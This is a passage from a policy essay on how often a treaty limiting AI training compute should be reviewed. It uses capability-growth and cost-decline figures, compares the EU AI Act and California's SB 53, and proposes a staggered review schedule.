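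The recent growth rate is less uncertain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. An early-2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth of 10-fold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, but in November growth was still about that fast. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore a reasonable basis for planning over the next year, but a poor one over the next five.

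Some measures move more slowly. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. At those rates, they would grow about 120-fold and 2,000-fold in five years. These figures measure resources, so they are a weak guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI also found that progress on several measures of capability had sped up since 2024, though perhaps mainly for tasks that are easy to check. Even the slowest of these rates is very fast for a treaty that governments review every five years.

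### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

Better algorithms and data steadily weaken a cap on training computation. Scher and colleagues note that by the time their agreement takes effect, a model trained at its limit of 10²⁴ operations could be much more capable than one trained at that scale today. Entry into force could take years, since the Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years after it opened for signature. Governments would probably need to reset the threshold as soon as the treaty took effect.

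Prices give some idea of how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell faster for mathematics than for games. For each level of performance, the decline slowed over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

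These are the costs of running models, which also depend on chip prices and competition, so they don't measure how quickly training becomes more efficient. But better algorithms and data probably make both training and running models cheaper.

Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year. A model that now needs 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, would fit under that limit in just over two years, or in 11 months if the fall were 13-fold a year. At the threefold rate, governments would have to cut the limit to 1/27 of its starting level after three years, and to 1/243 after five, to keep blocking the same capability.

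Cutting the training limit can make other limits too loose. The draft by Scher and colleagues also bans clusters of more than 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If governments cut the training limit to 10²³, the same unmonitored cluster could reach it in under five months, so they would have to review the two limits together.

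### How a treaty would change the pace

All these figures describe AI development without a treaty. A treaty that limited training would slow the progress its reviews had to track, but nobody knows by how much. Finke expects a training cap to slow AI development without pausing it, because algorithms and data would keep improving.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives a reason to expect a larger effect, which is that some new algorithms may show their advantages only in bigger training runs, so developers who could not scale up might discover fewer of them. Davidson also notes evidence against this in METR's recent study of Anthropic, which forecast no bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that study found AI capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed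 most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. Existing models could continue that research under a training cap alone, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as large training runs.

The right interval between reviews depends on how much the treaty's limits slow growth. It equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings the parties can tolerate between reviews. If they can tolerate tenfold growth, which is 3.3 doublings, they would have to meet every year at the present pace, every two years if the treaty halved that pace, and every four if it cut the pace to a quarter.

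The parties will not know which case applies when they sign. Published results could also suggest slow progress while a government was secretly breaking the limits. Reviewing the treaty often at first, then less often once inspections and test results both indicate that progress has slowed, would be safer than reviewing it at a constant interval.

### Dates, triggers and standing bodies

If a treaty sets a calendar date for its review, governments can prepare, and a state that dislikes the agenda cannot prevent the meeting by denying that one is necessary. But events may make a review necessary sooner. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast seemed much too conservative by early March. Governments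 that had set a treaty's thresholds in January on the same assumptions would have wanted to meet again within weeks.

A treaty could also require the parties to meet sooner if there is a serious AI incident or a model passes a capability test. But it is hard to measure whether a model has passed. Cotra reports that one model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set its trigger at 20 hours, one government could have cited the central estimate to avoid a meeting, and another could have cited the upper end of the interval to demand one.

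Drafters could settle this in advance by using the upper end of the interval. The parties would then sometimes meet unnecessarily, which is much less harmful than missing a dangerous advance, though repeated false alarms would make governments take meetings less seriously. Tests are also slow and incomplete. METR's evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks, and METR does not test every notable model. Developers might withhold their best models from testing, or train them to score just below the trigger.

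A standing technical body could follow developments between political meetings and change details that do not need ministers' approval, as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do with its lists of chemicals. It would need access to evidence that companies would rather keep private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. A treaty body should have at least that right, and preferably a confidential way to show governments the evidence.

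Governments may also disagree with the experts about what counts as risk. Finke considers a council that would have to approve any loosening of the limits, and warns that its members and the governments might weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently. The council could avoid some of this conflict by answering narrow questions, such as how much computation a given capability now requires. Governments would then decide at a periodic political review how much risk to accept. The review would also keep the council accountable, but a failure to agree there should not suspend the limits.

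### Review dates in two AI laws

The European Union's AI Act already sets different review schedules for different provisions. Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission must report on the law as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. Other reports, including one on how well supervision works, begin in August 2028.

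The Commission can change the Act's computation threshold without waiting for those reports or for a new law. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. At the hypothetical threefold rate of improvement, a developer could reach the same capability with one 81st of the computation after four years. The Commission's power to revise the threshold has a five-year sunset clause, but it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

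California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. These include the definition of a frontier model, which starts at 10²⁶ operations. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. Despite the annual review, California may therefore update its threshold more slowly than the Commission, which has no fixed date for revising its own but can do so directly.

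The Commission's arrangement would be harder to copy in a treaty, because the Commission acts within an established legal system. Two rival governments would probably insist on a way to overrule the technical body. They could still agree that its changes to the threshold take effect unless both object, so that neither could block a change alone.

### The costs of frequent review

A small foreign ministry may have one or two diplomats in Geneva covering every disarmament treaty. In November 2026 they had the conference on autonomous weapons, and in December they had two meetings on biological weapons. If an AI treaty added a conference every three months, large governments could send specialists to each one, while small ones would have to miss some or follow an ally's lead.

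Frequent political reviews can also turn into permanent bargaining. A government has less reason to make concessions when the next meeting is three months away, and it can keep linking the AI limits to unrelated disputes. Companies would struggle to plan data centres if the rules might change every quarter.

The parties would also learn little from meetings held too close together, as in Koremenos's model, where noise reduces the value of renegotiating. Even after METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, the upper bound of its estimate of one leading model's horizon was 2.3 times the central figure. At the present pace, the horizon grows only 1.8-fold in three months, so parties meeting quarterly could mistake measurement error for progress. In six months it grows 3.2-fold, which is easier to detect. Data from many models would narrow the uncertainty, but a treaty that slowed AI would make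 the change between reviews smaller and harder to measure.

Decisions take time to have an effect. If inspectors need nine months to apply a new rule, the next yearly review would have only three months of evidence about it. The parties might replace the rule before anyone knew whether it worked.

### An illustrative schedule

For these reasons, different provisions would probably need review at different intervals. The schedule below assumes that the treaty has no expiry date and takes effect while AI is progressing at its current pace.

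| Provision | Review | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | Every 6 months, by the technical body | They fall automatically by a set amount |
| Limits on unmonitored chips | Yearly, and whenever a training threshold falls | Existing limits continue |
| List of restricted research | Yearly, by the parties on expert advice | Existing list continues |
| Inspection methods and the treaty's overall operation | Every 2 years, by a political conference | Existing rules continue |
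| Conditions for loosening the limits | Every 4 years, at every second conference | Existing limits continue |
| The basic ban and the withdrawal clause | No fixed date, only by formal amendment | Existing text continues |

Training thresholds need the shortest review interval because they lose their effect fastest. Six months is about the shortest period in which the technical body could distinguish progress from measurement error. An automatic cut to the threshold would stop a deadlock from weakening the treaty. If training became three times as efficient each year, a cut of about 42 per cent every six months would keep pace. The technical body could cancel a cut if progress had slowed. Automatic cuts would still favour governments that want stricter limits, since they could gain by blocking agreement, so the parties might also set a floor below which the threshold could not fall without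 their consent.

Chip limits can be reviewed less often because owners need time to move or register hardware. Research restrictions affect universities as well as companies, and a list of restricted research that changed every few months would leave scientists unsure what was legal. Two years would give inspectors time to try an inspection method and report on it before the political conference. It would also give diplomats time to negotiate, though governments have allowed two years just to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons.

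Reviewing the conditions for loosening the limits requires the longest record, because a short period without incidents may only show that the limits are working. Reviewing them every four years would also give companies fewer chances to lobby for an early end to the limits. The basic ban and the withdrawal clause need no scheduled review, since better algorithms would not make their wording outdated and a fixed date would encourage governments to reopen them.

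Besides meeting on these dates, the parties would have to meet within 30 days if the upper end of the technical body's estimate crossed an agreed level or an AI system caused a serious incident. Any emergency limit would stay in force until the parties replaced it. The six-monthly threshold review would become yearly if four successive technical reports showed progress at half the starting pace or less and inspectors found no large violation. It would return to every six months if progress sped up again.
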